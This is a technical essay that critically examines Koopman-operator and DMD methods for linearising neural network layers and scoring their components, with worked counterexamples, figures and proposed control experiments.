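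The embedding theorems also require compactness. Iterating the doubling block sends almost every state to infinity, so there is no bounded region to reconstruct. A block that shrinks towards a fixed point stays bounded, but its attractor is a single point, with dimension zero. In both cases, the long-run behaviour has little to do with the activations the block receives in the network. Blocks that end in a bounded function such as tanh avoid divergence, because their outputs always stay inside a cube.

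### Forty-nine snapshots and no delay vector

Liang and colleagues cite the theorem for "the number of required iterations that preserves the structure of the state space", and therefore record 49 snapshots for the layer that maps 64 numbers to 24. They set $d$ to the smallest width in the block, which is a sensible upper bound because after one step the aligned block's states lie in a space of at most 24 dimensions.

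In the theorem, however, $2d+1$ is the length of one delay vector, so the 49 measurements together identify a single state. Fitting a map from windows to their successors requires at least one more measurement, and normally many more. The number of transitions a regression needs depends on how many coefficients it has and how nonlinear the block is, and it can't be derived from the theorem.

Liang and colleagues never form the delay vector either, because their matrix takes one snapshot at a time. Stacking the snapshots would give a vector of $49 \times 64 = 3{,}136$ numbers, which their trajectory would fill exactly once, leaving no transition to fit. Since each snapshot already contains all 64 activations, it identifies the state without any delays. Takens's embedding theorem therefore has no bearing on their fitted matrix and gives no reason to prefer the number of snapshots they recorded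 over 20 or 200.

### Replacing layers with delay operators

Aswani and colleagues do use delay vectors. Each input yields 12 states: the outputs of $F_0$, the ten inserted layers and $F_1$. They arrange these states in a Hankel matrix, fit an operator with DMD, and use its prediction in place of $F_1$. In the digit experiments below, the window holds ten states and the data come from 500 trajectories.

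| Network | Original accuracy | First hidden layer replaced | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin-yang | 98.4% | 91.3% | 75.8% | 97.3% |
| MNIST digits | 97.20% | 92.04% | 94.81% | 95.80% |

The abstract of the published version gives the accuracy only for the best layer of each network, 97.3% and 95.8%. Error rates show the effect of replacing a layer more clearly. In the yin-yang network, replacing the third layer raises the error rate from 1.6% to 2.7%, but replacing the second raises it to 24.2%. In the digit network, the error rate rises from 2.8% to 4.2% for the last layer and to 8.0% for the first. For comparison, logistic regression on the raw pixels, which has no hidden layers, typically misclassifies about 8% of MNIST test digits.

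Two plots show different values for the digit network's first layer. One shows 66.66% with a delay of 1 and 92.04% with a delay of 10, while the other shows 63.53% and 90.21%. The differences are too small to affect the main pattern.

Using delays improves accuracy substantially. With a delay of 1, which is ordinary DMD on single snapshots, the digit network's accuracy falls to 66.66% when the operator replaces the first layer and to 28.22% when it replaces the last. With ten states in the window, replacing the last layer gives the best result of the three.

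It is tempting to conclude that the delays have linearised the layer. But a delay of 1 is a very weak baseline, because a single matrix has to fit all the transitions along the chain, and only one of the 11 transitions in each trajectory belongs to $F_1$. Suppose the inserted layers simply passed their input on unchanged, and leave the padding aside. If $K^*$ is the best linear fit to $F_1$ alone, least squares over the 11 transitions gives

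$$K = \tfrac{1}{11}\,(10\,I + K^*).$$

The matrix would then mostly copy its input, and the network's accuracy could collapse even if $F_1$ were perfectly linear. In that extreme case a longer window wouldn't help, since the windows before the tenth inserted layer and before $F_1$ would be identical. The large gain from 28.22% to 95.80% therefore suggests that the trained layers do change the state, and that the window indicates the operator's position in the chain. Part of the gain may come from this positional information alone.

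### Linear in what?

The operator's prediction is linear in the outputs of the ten inserted ReLU layers, so it is generally nonlinear in the output of $F_0$, which is the only input $F_1$ receives in the original network.

One reply is that Koopman theory allows any nonlinear observables, and the outputs of the inserted layers are nonlinear functions of the original state. On this view, the chain is a lifting, much like adding $x_1^2$ in the two-variable example, and only the step after the lifting has to be linear. This is a fair defence of the word "Koopman". In later work, Aswani and Jabari use an autoencoder for the lifting instead.

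The trouble is that a lifting can do the layer's work in advance. Take

$$F_1(a,b) = \max(0,\,a-b),$$

and insert one new layer

$$G(a,b) = \big(\max(0,\,a-b),\ 0\big).$$

$G$ has the same form as the layers that Aswani and colleagues insert, and it satisfies their training objective perfectly, because applying $F_1$ after $G$ gives the same result as $F_1$ alone. The three inputs $(3,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(1,3)$ show what happens:

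| Original input | Output of $G$ | Output of $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(3,1)$ | $(2,0)$ | $2$ |
| $(2,2)$ | $(0,0)$ | $0$ |
| $(1,3)$ | $(0,0)$ | $0$ |

On the outputs of $G$, the layer $F_1$ is exactly linear, since it returns the first entry and can be replaced by the matrix $(1, 0)$ without error. On the original inputs, no linear formula gives the same results, even with a constant term. The middle input is the midpoint of the other two, so any such formula that is right for those two returns $1$ there instead of $0$. The inserted layer $G$ now performs the nonlinear part of the computation, which the perfect fit to $F_1$ doesn't show.

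Whether this happens in the trained chains is unknown, but nothing in the training objective prevents it. Two simple comparisons, neither of which Aswani and colleagues report, would help to find out. The first is a plain regression from the original output of $F_0$ to the output of $F_1$, with a constant term and the same 500 inputs, which would measure the accuracy achievable without any inserted layers. If it also reached about 95% for the last layer, this would mostly show that the network still works with a linear layer there. The second would replace the trained chain with ReLU layers whose weights are random, and fit a linear map from their outputs to the output of $F_1$. The random layers are not fitted to $F_1$, so if they did as well as the trained chain, any sufficiently rich set of nonlinear features would suffice, and the dynamics of the chain would explain little.

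### Windows longer than a trajectory

Aswani and colleagues also present the eigenvalues of DMD and the right singular vectors of the data as evidence that delay coordinates suit the problem. A right singular vector of a Hankel matrix is a pattern over time, with one entry for each column. In their plots, which include delays of 50 and 100, these vectors look like sine waves. A linear system whose eigenvalues lie on the unit circle also produces sine waves, so the delays seem to have uncovered linear dynamics.

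But one trajectory has only 12 states, so a window of 50 successive states would have to span at least five trajectories, and a window of 100 at least nine. Aswani and colleagues concatenate the trajectories of different inputs, so judging by their lengths, these windows apparently run across the joins.

If it is right, the joins alone could produce the sine waves. If every input gave the same trajectory, the concatenated record would repeat every 12 steps, whatever the layers compute. Its delay operator would only need the rule $x(k+12) = x(k)$, whose eigenvalues all lie on the unit circle, at multiples of 30 degrees. Over a whole number of repeats, one could choose the singular vectors to be a constant and sine waves with periods of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2 steps.

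Real trajectories differ between inputs but share a 12-step pattern, because each passes through the same layers in the same order. When the replaced layer narrows the state, padding with $-1$ strengthens this pattern by putting the same marker at every twelfth step of the concatenated record.

The same question arises at a delay of 10, which was used for the reported accuracies. A window of ten states and its successor span 11 states, so each trajectory contains only two such transitions. If Aswani and colleagues concatenate the trajectories before stacking, 500 trajectories give 6,000 states and 5,990 transitions, of which only 1,000 stay within one input. The other 4,990 mix two inputs, and many of them require the operator to predict one digit's activations from another's. The accuracy would then be impressive in a way, since the operator would have learned to replace $F_1$ despite mostly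 irrelevant data. If they stack each trajectory separately, no transition mixes inputs at a delay of 10, but delays of 50 and 100 become impossible.

An easy way to check this would be to build windows of at most 11 states within each trajectory and see whether the sine waves remain. Another would be to change the number of inserted layers from ten to, say, 14. Each trajectory would then have 16 states, and if the waves come from the joins, their longest period should change from 12 steps to 16.

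## Other ways of lifting the state: polynomials, kernels and autoencoders

Delay coordinates lift a state by adding its past values. The extra coordinates can also be computed from the current state alone, as $x_1^2$ was in the two-variable example, in which case a feed-forward network needs no invented time steps. Researchers have used products of activations, bell-shaped functions and the outputs of a second neural network as these extra coordinates.

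### Extended DMD

*A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator* (Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley, 2014) describes a general method called extended DMD. It starts from pairs of a state $x_j$ and its successor $y_j$. These pairs may come from many short runs.

1. Choose a dictionary, which is a list of observables $\Psi(x) = (\psi_1(x), \dots, \psi_N(x))$.
2. Lift the data by computing $\Psi(x_j)$ and $\Psi(y_j)$ for every pair.
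3. Find the matrix $K$ that minimises $\sum_j \|\Psi(y_j) - K\Psi(x_j)\|^2$.
4. Map the prediction $K\Psi(x)$ back to a state. If the dictionary contains the state's own coordinates, this only means reading off those entries.

If the dictionary contains only the state's coordinates, this is ordinary DMD. Adding the constant function 1 supplies the constant term that ordinary DMD lacks.

The matrix can be exact at every step if the Koopman operator maps each function in the dictionary to a linear combination of functions in the dictionary, as it did for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1^2$ in the two-variable example. *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (2026) calls the span of such a dictionary an invariant subspace. Williams and colleagues point out that a dictionary's span typically isn't invariant, and that the fit then leaves a residual.

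A map with one variable shows what goes wrong:

$$f(x) = \tfrac12\,(3x - x^3), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

It leaves $-1$, $0$ and $1$ unchanged and moves every other state towards $1$ or $-1$, depending on its sign, so it works like a crude classifier. The successor of $x$ contains $x^3$, so we add $x^3$ to the dictionary. But the successor of $x^3$ is

$$\tfrac18\,(27x^3 - 27x^5 + 9x^7 - x^9),$$

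which calls for $x^5$, $x^7$ and $x^9$. The highest degree triples each time, so no finite set of polynomials closes, apart from the constants.

If we stop at $(x, x^3)$ and fit to inputs spread evenly over the interval, the matrix is approximately

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ 0.502 & 0.696 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row of the matrix is exact, and the second is an approximation. Starting from $0.5$, the map gives $0.688$, $0.869$, $0.975$ and continues towards $1$. The matrix gives $0.688$, $0.862$, $1.003$, and by the ninth step it has reached $-0.16$. Its eigenvalues are a complex pair of magnitude $1.14$, so its predictions oscillate with growing amplitude, whereas the map converges without oscillating.

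Recomputing $x^3$ from the predicted $x$ after every step would remove the error, because the first row is exact. Fathi and colleagues recommend re-encoding in this way periodically, but each re-encoding is a nonlinear operation. *Data-driven discovery of Koopman eigenfunctions for control* (2017) calls this lack of closure a fundamental issue and recommends validating eigenfunctions before building a model from them. To validate a candidate $\varphi$, one can check on new data that it satisfies $\varphi(f(x)) = \lambda\varphi(x)$.

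### The size of a dictionary, and kernels

There are $\binom{n+d}{d}$ monomials of total degree at most $d$ in $n$ variables. For 32 activations and degree 2, this gives 561: the constant, 32 single activations, 32 squares and 496 products of two different activations. Degree 3 gives 6,545. For a language-model state with 2,048 entries, degree 2 gives about 2.1 million, and a square matrix with that many rows has 4.4 trillion entries.

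A kernel is a formula that computes the inner product of two lifted vectors directly from the original states, so the lifted vectors never have to be written out. For example, $(1 + x^\top y)^2$ equals the inner product of the two degree-2 liftings, up to fixed scale factors on the monomials. With 32 activations, it replaces a sum of 561 terms with a sum of 32 terms, one addition and one squaring. Brunton and colleagues note that the kernel version needs no more computation than ordinary DMD. It doesn't guarantee a good fit, though, and a later section describes its failure on language models.

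Low-degree polynomials can still approximate ReLU units well. For a standard normal input, adding $x^2$ to the best line raises the explained variance from 73% to 97%. Adding $x^3$ does not improve the fit, because $\max(0,x) = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12|x|$ and the second term is symmetric about zero. However, the best quadratic is accurate only where most inputs lie, and at $x = 10$ it gives about 25 instead of 10.

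### One matrix for four layers

Sugishita, Kinjo and Ohkubo (2024), in *Extraction of nonlinearity in neural networks with Koopman operator*, used extended DMD to study how much nonlinearity a trained network needs. Their digit classifier has 784 input pixels, five hidden layers of 20 units each, and 10 outputs. The first hidden layer has no activation function, and the other four use ReLU. They paired the states at the first and last hidden layers, which needed no alignment because the layers have equal widths, and fitted one matrix to replace all four ReLU layers.

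They fitted the matrix on the 58,052 MNIST training images that the network classified correctly, and tested it on 10,000 others. Besides monomials, they tried the state itself together with Gaussian functions $\exp(-0.001\,\|x-c\|^2)$, with centres $c$ chosen at random from the recorded states.

| Dictionary | Number of functions | Accuracy | Error in the last hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monomials up to degree 1 | 21 | 79.71% | 6.62 |
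| Monomials up to degree 2 | 231 | 93.54% | 3.23 |
| Gaussians | 231 | 94.69% | 2.38 |
| Monomials up to degree 3 | 1,771 | 95.67% | 2.00 |
| Gaussians | 1,771 | 96.01% | 1.32 |
| Original network | – | 95.62% | – |

Sugishita and colleagues conclude that limited nonlinearity is enough for this task. They first suspected this after using a larger dictionary, which capped the degree of each variable separately. With 20 variables and a cap of 2, it has about 3.5 billion monomials, which they handled with a compressed format called a tensor train. The error was already low at a cap of 3. They acknowledge that this dictionary includes products such as $x_1^2x_2^2\cdots x_{20}^2$, which has total degree 40, so the table is better evidence for their conclusion.

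The first row is a linear regression with a constant term. Using its matrix makes the whole digit network a linear classifier, since neither the first hidden layer nor the output layer has an activation function. Logistic regression, also a linear classifier, gets about 92% of digits right, so this network seems to rely on nonlinearity more than the task requires. The comparison puts the matrix at a slight disadvantage, because the linear regression minimises the error in the hidden state rather than the number of wrong answers.

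A polynomial description can also be larger than the layers it replaces, even when their nonlinearity is limited. The four replaced layers have 1,680 weights and constants. Predicting the 20 final activations from 1,771 monomials takes 35,420 coefficients, 21 times as many.

The replacement also behaves differently from the original network. With the larger Gaussian dictionary, it is 0.39 percentage points more accurate, so the two must disagree on at least 39 of the 10,000 images. Sugishita and colleagues show examples in which the replacement's answer is correct although several predicted activations are far off, and explain that only the largest output determines the answer. As they added more Gaussian functions, accuracy levelled off while the error in the hidden state kept falling.

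They also compressed the matrix, in which about ten singular values account for 99% of the total. With 20% to 40% of the original number of parameters, the compressed version reached about 80% accuracy and did better than pruning, which deletes small weights. But the linear regression in the first row also reaches about 80% accuracy with 420 coefficients, 25% of the original number, so the lifting may have contributed little at this level of compression. After brief retraining, the advantage over pruning disappeared. Before retraining, the compression results on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, were similar to those on digits.

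### Koopman autoencoders

Williams and colleagues left open which dictionary is best. *Extended dynamic mode decomposition with dictionary learning* (2017) trains a neural network to choose it. A Koopman autoencoder also trains a decoder to map the lifted state back to the original state. According to *Information Shapes Koopman Representation* (2025), such models are widely used, but there isn't yet enough theory to guide their training.

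Aswani and Jabari apply one to trained residual networks with four blocks. One network has width 10 and sorts points of the yin-yang symbol into yin, yang and dots. The other has width 784 and classifies MNIST digits. Let $x_i$ be the state after the first layer and $x_j$ the state before the last layer. Their model predicts $x_j$ with an encoder $\varphi$, a square matrix $K$ and a decoder $\delta$:

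$$x_j \approx \delta\big(K\varphi(x_i)\big).$$

The lifted state has 20 entries for the yin-yang network and 800 for the digit network. Before training, the states are centred, projected, scaled and rotated to make the two layers comparable.

The training loss has four terms. The first makes the decoder undo the encoder, the second makes $K\varphi(x_i)$ match $\varphi(x_j)$, and the third penalises errors in the decoded prediction. The fourth is meant to preserve the shape of the data:

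$$\big(\|x\|^2 - \|\varphi(x)\|^2\big)^2.$$

Aswani and Jabari describe this term as preserving distances between points. As printed, it compares only the lengths of vectors, so an encoder could preserve every length while sending $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to the same point. In their experiments, though, the autoencoder with the strongest penalty produced the lifted states with the topology closest to the original. They measured topology by counting clusters and holes at various distance scales.

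Replacing the four blocks with the autoencoder lowers accuracy from 99.31% to 98.75% on the yin-yang task and from 99.03% to 98.53% on digits.

Aswani and Jabari write the operator as $K = \exp(G/k)^k$, where $G$ is a trained matrix, so that $k$ equal small steps lead from the first layer to the last hidden one. Decoding after each step gives a series of intermediate states. On digits, the number of separate clusters decreases along this series, as it does through the real network's blocks, although the autoencoder was trained only on the first and last hidden layers. But moving each state in a straight line from its first position to its last might also merge the clusters gradually. They suggest training on all the intermediate layers to make the path more faithful.

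#### Removing a class

A matrix exponential always has an inverse, which the editing experiment uses. To remove a class, Aswani and Jabari collect the lifted final states of that class and apply $K^{-1}$ to find the lifted inputs that lead to them. They then choose new outputs for these inputs. To remove the digit 4, they send its states to the cluster of 9s. EMMET, an algorithm originally made for editing transformer weights, adjusts $K$ to produce the new outputs while leaving the outputs for other classes roughly unchanged.

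| Class removed | Accuracy on it before | Accuracy on it after |
|---|---|---|
| Yin | 98.78% | 85.01% |
| Yang | 98.27% | 78.88% |
| Dots | 99.97% | 62.52% |
| Digit 1 | 99.23% | 0% |
| Digit 4 | 98.29% | 0% |
| Digit 7 | 98.01% | 0% |

They report that the remaining digits were unaffected. They attribute the contrast to neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to gather the final hidden states of each class tightly around one point. The digit network shows this collapse strongly, but the yin-yang network doesn't.

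The edit changes the autoencoder's matrix and leaves the original network's weights unchanged, so the original still recognises 4s. A rule that replaces every answer "4" with "9" would produce the same result in the table.

Edits can also produce lifted vectors that correspond to no state. In the two-variable example, the matrix multiplies $x_1$ by 0.5 and $x_1^2$ by 0.25. If we change the second multiplier to 0.3, the lifted state $(2, 1, 4)$ goes to $(1, 0.85, 1.2)$, whose third entry is no longer the square of the first. Sending the 4s to an existing cluster largely avoids this problem, because the decoder has already learned to decode vectors there.

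### Several resting states

A classifier assigns many inputs to a few classes. If it were a dynamical system run for a long time, each class would naturally be a separate resting state, as $1$ and $-1$ are for the map $f$ above. Polynomials failed to close for that map, but one might hope that a better dictionary would.

It can't, if its functions are continuous. Suppose a lifting $F$ with finitely many coordinates satisfies $F(f(x)) = KF(x)$ exactly. The states stay between $-1$ and $1$, so the lifted trajectories are bounded, and there is a constant $C$ such that no power of $K$ enlarges a difference between two lifted states by more than a factor of $C$. Now take any $x$ between 0 and 1 and follow it backwards. The state $x_{-k}$ from $k$ steps earlier approaches 0 as $k$ grows, and 0 is a fixed point, so

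$$\|F(x) - F(0)\| = \|K^k\big(F(x_{-k}) - F(0)\big)\| \le C\,\|F(x_{-k}) - F(0)\| \to 0.$$

Hence $F(x) = F(0)$. The same argument works for negative $x$, so $F$ is constant and carries no information about the state.

Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, prove a general theorem for continuous-time systems. A limit set is what a trajectory approaches in the long run, such as a resting state or a cycle. Suppose a connected region contains more than one limit set, but at most countably many, and every trajectory stays in a compact part of the region. Then every continuous lifting to a finite-dimensional linear system maps all the limit sets to the same set, so it can't be one-to-one. In a linear system, the states that share a limit set form a closed set. A lifting that kept the limit sets apart would therefore divide the connected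 region into countably many disjoint closed pieces, which is impossible.

One of their examples is $dx/dt = x - x^3$, which has the same three resting states as $f$. Away from 0, the observable $x^{-2} - 1$ decays exponentially, as in a linear system. However, it has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so it measures how close the state is to a resting state but not which one.

The theorem also affects liftings learned from data. Liu and colleagues show that if a continuous lifting separates two limit sets, it can't fit the data perfectly once the samples are dense enough and the time step is short enough. A lifting with some error can still separate them, so the result doesn't rule out a useful approximation.

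The counterexamples of Arathoon and Kvalheim refute the broader claim by Brunton and colleagues, but they don't help with classifiers. Some of their trajectories go to infinity, which violates a condition of the theorem, and their basic construction uses saddle points, which attract states from some directions and repel them in others. Arathoon and Kvalheim also warn that several attracting resting states remain an obstacle.

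A block that the network uses only once can still have an exact lifting. The obstruction arises when one matrix must be correct at every future step. For a single use, the dictionary only has to give the next state as a linear combination of its entries, as $(x, x^3)$ does for $f$, because the first row of its matrix is exact. In principle, even $n$ repetitions can be lifted exactly, because the vector $(x, f(x), \dots, f^n(x))$ already contains every state and the matrix only has to shift the entries.

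The limit does matter for Liang and colleagues' procedure when an iterated block has several attracting states, and for recurrent networks that settle into one of several answers. In these cases, a finite matrix can be accurate for a while, or within the region that leads to one attracting state, but its long-run behaviour will be wrong for some starting states.

### How much the encoder does

A richer lifting makes the last step easier to fit, but may itself perform the block's computation before that step. The same trade-off arose with inserted layers, and the shift matrix is an extreme case of it. In the digit autoencoder, the encoder and decoder have about 3.2 million parameters, while $K$ has 640,000 entries.

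Using the same encoder for both layers limits this less than one might expect. Suppose the first-layer states and the final states lie in different regions, and the network's map $f$ between them is invertible on the data. An encoder could then return $(f(x), 1)$ in the first region and $(x, 0.1)$ in the second. The matrix

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

advances these vectors perfectly, and a decoder can recover both layers. All that $K$ does is change a marker from 1 to 0.1, while the encoder computes $f$. The shape-preserving term discourages this solution if $f$ changes the lengths of the states, which gives the term a second use that Aswani and Jabari don't mention. They gave it a weight of 1 on the yin-yang task but only 0.001 on digits, where the editing worked.

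A fixed dictionary can't hide the computation in this way. Anyone can write down the monomials of degree 2 without seeing the network, so everything specific to the network is in the fitted coefficients. But the matrix of coefficients is large, and its individual entries, such as the effect of $x_3x_7$ on one unit, are hard to interpret.

For an autoencoder, the entries of $K$ mean even less, because any invertible change of the lifted coordinates changes them. The eigenvalues stay the same, and Aswani and Jabari leave to future work whether they can be used to learn anything about the network. A simple first test would fix $K$ at several random invertible matrices with different eigenvalues and train only the encoder and decoder. If the digit accuracy stayed near 98.5% each time, the eigenvalues of the fitted matrix would have little to do with the network. If it dropped, there would be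 more reason to ask whether those eigenvalues match the spectrum of the true Koopman operator, which is difficult to recover from data.

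## From linear operators to the contribution of each component

Once every block has a matrix, the product of the matrices stands in for the whole network:

$$K = K_m K_{m-1} \cdots K_1.$$

Fitting each block of the toy network to the activations from the two inputs $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, without any iteration, gives

$$K_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & -0.25 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_3 = (1, -1).$$

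Their product is $K = (0.5, -0.5)$, which represents the formula $(a-b)/2$ from the first section. It isn't obvious how much of this result to attribute to $K_2$, because the factors multiply rather than add. Liang and colleagues base their answer on determinants.

### From a derivative to a credit score

Suppose all the matrices are $n \times n$. Let $P$ be the product of the matrices after block $i$ and $Q$ the product of those before it, so that $K = P K_i Q$. Changing $K_i$ by $\Delta$ changes $K$ by $P \Delta Q$. If we write the $n^2$ entries of a matrix row by row as one long vector, this becomes

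$$\operatorname{Vec}(P\Delta Q) = (P \otimes Q^\top)\operatorname{Vec}(\Delta).$$

The Kronecker product $P \otimes Q^\top$ is the $n^2 \times n^2$ matrix that results from replacing each entry $p$ of $P$ with the block $p\,Q^\top$. It is the derivative of $K$ with respect to $K_i$. Liang and colleagues print it with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged, which doesn't affect the determinant:

$$\det \frac{\partial K}{\partial K_i} = (\det P)^n (\det Q)^n = \prod_{s \ne i} (\det K_s)^n.$$

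They call the absolute value of this determinant the block sensitivity, $\mathrm{BS}_i$. The formula is a theorem, but the next step is a stipulation. They declare credit to be inversely proportional to sensitivity. For two blocks,

$$\frac{\mathrm{BS}_i}{\mathrm{BS}_j} = \left(\frac{|\det K_j|}{|\det K_i|}\right)^n,$$

so credit should be proportional to $|\det K_i|^n$. Liang and colleagues drop the exponent and define block credit as proportional to $|\det K_i|$. This leaves the ranking unchanged but not the ratios. With $n = 24$, a block with twice the credit of another has a sensitivity about 16.8 million times smaller.

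The inversion needs a stronger argument than their analogy with backpropagation. Take two blocks that each multiply a single number, the first by $10$ and the second by $0.1$. Adding $0.01$ to the first multiplier changes the product by $0.001$, and adding it to the second changes the product by $0.1$. The credits are $10$ and $0.1$, so the block where a small edit has the larger effect gets the lower credit. An engineer looking for the smallest patch would want the opposite ranking. Changing either multiplier by 1% changes the product by 1%, so an engineer who edits by percentage has no reason to rank one block above the other. Backpropagation doesn't support the inversion, since plain gradient descent makes its largest updates to the weights with the largest derivatives.

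### Rectangular and singular operators

The theorem requires square matrices of equal size, but neither test network has them. For a rectangular $K_i$, Liang and colleagues replace $|\det K_i|$ with $\sqrt{\det(K_i^\top K_i)}$ if the block widens the state and with $\sqrt{\det(K_i K_i^\top)}$ if it narrows it. Each expression equals the product of the singular values of $K_i$. In the toy network, $f_3$ gets a credit of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ get $0.5$ each.

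This generalised determinant still describes a change of volume, but the derivation no longer works because generalised determinants aren't multiplicative. For example, if one block sends $x$ to $(0, x)$ and the next sends $(a,b)$ to $a$, each has a generalised determinant of 1, but their composition sends every input to 0.

A block's credit also depends on its width, because the credit is the product of the block's singular values and wider blocks can have more of them. In the 81-128-64-24-10 classifier, the first operator has 81 singular values and the last has 10. If all of them were 1.1, the credits would be about 2,250 for the first block and 2.6 for the last. If all of them were 0.9, the credits would be about 0.0002 and 0.35. The first block would rank far above the last at 1.1 and far below it at 0.9, although in each case both blocks scale every direction they keep by the same factor.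 Using the geometric mean of the singular values instead of their product would solve this problem.

If a determinant is zero, Liang and colleagues use the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. The score then jumps. A block that multiplies one entry by 2 and the other by 0.001 has a credit of 0.002, but if it deletes the second entry altogether, its credit rises to 2. Eigenvalues can also misstate the change in volume. The matrix

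$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

has 1 as its only nonzero eigenvalue, but it stretches the one direction it keeps by a factor of about 10.05. The nonzero singular values would give the right factor and agree with the rectangular formula.

### Two digit classifiers

In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues treated each layer of LeNet-5 as a block and computed its credit from the mean of ten operators, each fitted with a new random alignment matrix. The convolution layers, which apply small filters across the image, ranked highest, followed by the dense layers and then the pooling layers, which shrink the image by summarising small patches. They also scored the individual filters of the two convolution layers. They consider the layer ranking consistent with human perception and with the purpose of the design. They publish only bars, which they call an "abstract illustration",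 and not the credits themselves. Close values are given equal ranks.

The widths and types of the layers may explain part of this ranking. In the original LeNet-5, the first convolution turns 1,024 pixels into 4,704 numbers, so its credit is a product of up to 1,024 singular values, compared with ten for the last dense layer. Pooling's low position in the ranking could be even less informative. If a pooling layer averages patches of four numbers, the rows of its matrix are perpendicular and have length $1/2$, so every singular value is $1/2$. The first pooling layer has 1,176 outputs, so its exact credit is $2^{-1176}$, about $10^{-354}$, whatever the network has learned. If the layer added the four numbers instead, and the next layer's weights were divided by four, the network would compute the same function, but the pooling layer's credit would be $2^{1176}$.

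In the other experiment, Liang and colleagues reduced the digit images to $9 \times 9$ pixels and multiplied the fitted matrices of the fully connected classifier into one $10 \times 81$ matrix $K$. They interpreted the entry $K^{ij}$ as the importance of pixel $j$ to output $i$. They displayed these weights as heat maps next to sample images and judged that the weights capture the main pixels of the digits.

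A single matrix gives each output the same weights for every image. In the toy network, the weights are always $(0.5, -0.5)$, but the true gradient of the output is $(0, -4)$ at $(3,1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ at $(1,3)$. Small changes to the first number therefore have no effect at $(3,1)$, but at $(1,3)$ they have as much effect as equal changes to the second number. Multiplying each weight by the pixel's value would give a different map for each image, but the weights would still be the same.

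The preprint gives no approximation error for either network, no test in which a block is removed, and no comparison with another method. Liang and colleagues say they leave out backpropagation because it makes a layer's sensitivity depend only on the layers after it, and because it measures the effect on the loss rather than a block's role in the whole function. The first reason is mistaken, because the gradient of a layer's weights also depends on the activations from earlier layers. The second is a real difference, but one can differentiate an output instead of the loss. A ranking by gradients would have been a useful baseline.

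### Same function, different credit

Doubling the weights and constants of $f_1$ and halving the weights of $f_2$ leaves the toy network's output unchanged for every input. Refitting the matrices to the new activations gives different credits:

| | Credit of $f_1$ | Credit of $f_2$ | Credit of $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| Rescaled network | 2 | 0.125 | 1.41 |

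$f_1$ moves from tied for last to first. The effect grows quickly with width: for two successive bias-free ReLU layers of width 10, the same change multiplies one determinant by $2^{10}$ and divides the other by $2^{10}$, so the ratio of their credits changes by a factor of $2^{20}$, about a million.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) gives the general form of this symmetry, in which each hidden ReLU unit can be rescaled by any positive factor, independently of the others. Therefore, if the fitted operators are square and invertible, only the product of all the credits is fixed, and rescaling the units can divide that product among the blocks in any proportion without changing what the network computes.

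Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, makes invariance a basic requirement for such scores, meaning that ReLU networks that compute the same function should lead to the same choice of units to remove. A common method, which removes the units whose activations vary least, is not invariant. Asiaee rescaled the last hidden units of a small image classifier by random factors between 0.01 and 100 and used the method to choose half of the units to keep. The overlap between the choices before and after rescaling (units in both sets divided by units in either) was 0.346, compared with 0.333 for random choices. Multiplying the variance by the squared length of the unit's outgoing weights makes the score invariant, because the effects of rescaling on the two factors cancel, and the overlap was then exactly 1. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network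 Parameterizations* (2024) reports an invariant criterion that matches the accuracy of removing the smallest weights in image classifiers, so invariance need not make pruning worse.

Apart from the rescaling problem, a block that changes the output can have the same credit as one that does nothing. Every rotation has determinant 1, as the identity does, but a rotation can change every output. A swap of two entries, whose determinant is $-1$, has the same credit as the identity, but inserting one before $f_3$ changes the sign of every nonzero output. A block that multiplies one entry by 1,000 and the other by 0.001 also has a credit of 1.

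A block's score also doesn't depend on its position, which Liang and colleagues state as a theorem, but its contribution does. Suppose the output is the first entry of the final state, and one block multiplies the first entry by ten while another swaps the two entries. For an input $(a,b)$, the output is $b$ if the swap comes last, so the multiplication has no effect, and $10b$ if the swap comes first. The multiplying block has a score of 10 in both orders.

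### All hidden units as one state

Moon scores individual hidden units, separately at each input, using the state $h$ that stacks all hidden activations. Let $B$ be the Jacobian of $h$ with respect to the input, and $C$ the Jacobian of the output with respect to $h$. For a system $h_{k+1} = A h_k + B u_k$ with inputs $u_k$, control engineers use a controllability Gramian to describe how easily the inputs move the state in each direction, and an observability Gramian to describe how visible each direction is at the output. Moon sets $A = 0$ because a feed-forward network has no recurrence, which reduces the two matrices to

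$$W_C = BB^\top, \qquad W_O = C^\top C.$$

The square roots of the eigenvalues of $W_C W_O$ are called Hankel singular values, $\sigma_i$. With $v_i$ the corresponding unit eigenvectors, the importance of hidden unit $j$ is

$$\operatorname{Imp}(j) = \sum_i \sigma_i\, v_{i,j}^2.$$

Moon demonstrates this on a network with one input, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output, evaluated at the input 0.5. The last column of the table gives the part of the input's effect on the output that passes through each unit. This column follows from the same weights by the chain rule and doesn't come from Moon.

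| Hidden unit | Entry of $B$ | Entry of $C$ | Importance | Effect passing through the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | 0.740 | 0 | 0.191 | 0.200 |
| Layer 1, second | −0.238 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.088 |
| Layer 2, first | 0.464 | 0.689 | 0.075 | 0.320 |
| Layer 2, second | 0.073 | −0.438 | 0.002 | −0.032 |

In each layer, the effects add up to 0.288, the slope of the whole network at this input. The only nonzero Hankel singular value is also 0.288. The two numbers agree because the nonzero Hankel singular values are always the singular values of $CB$, the Jacobian from input to output. These values describe the network as a whole, so they can't be used to identify which hidden units contribute to the output.

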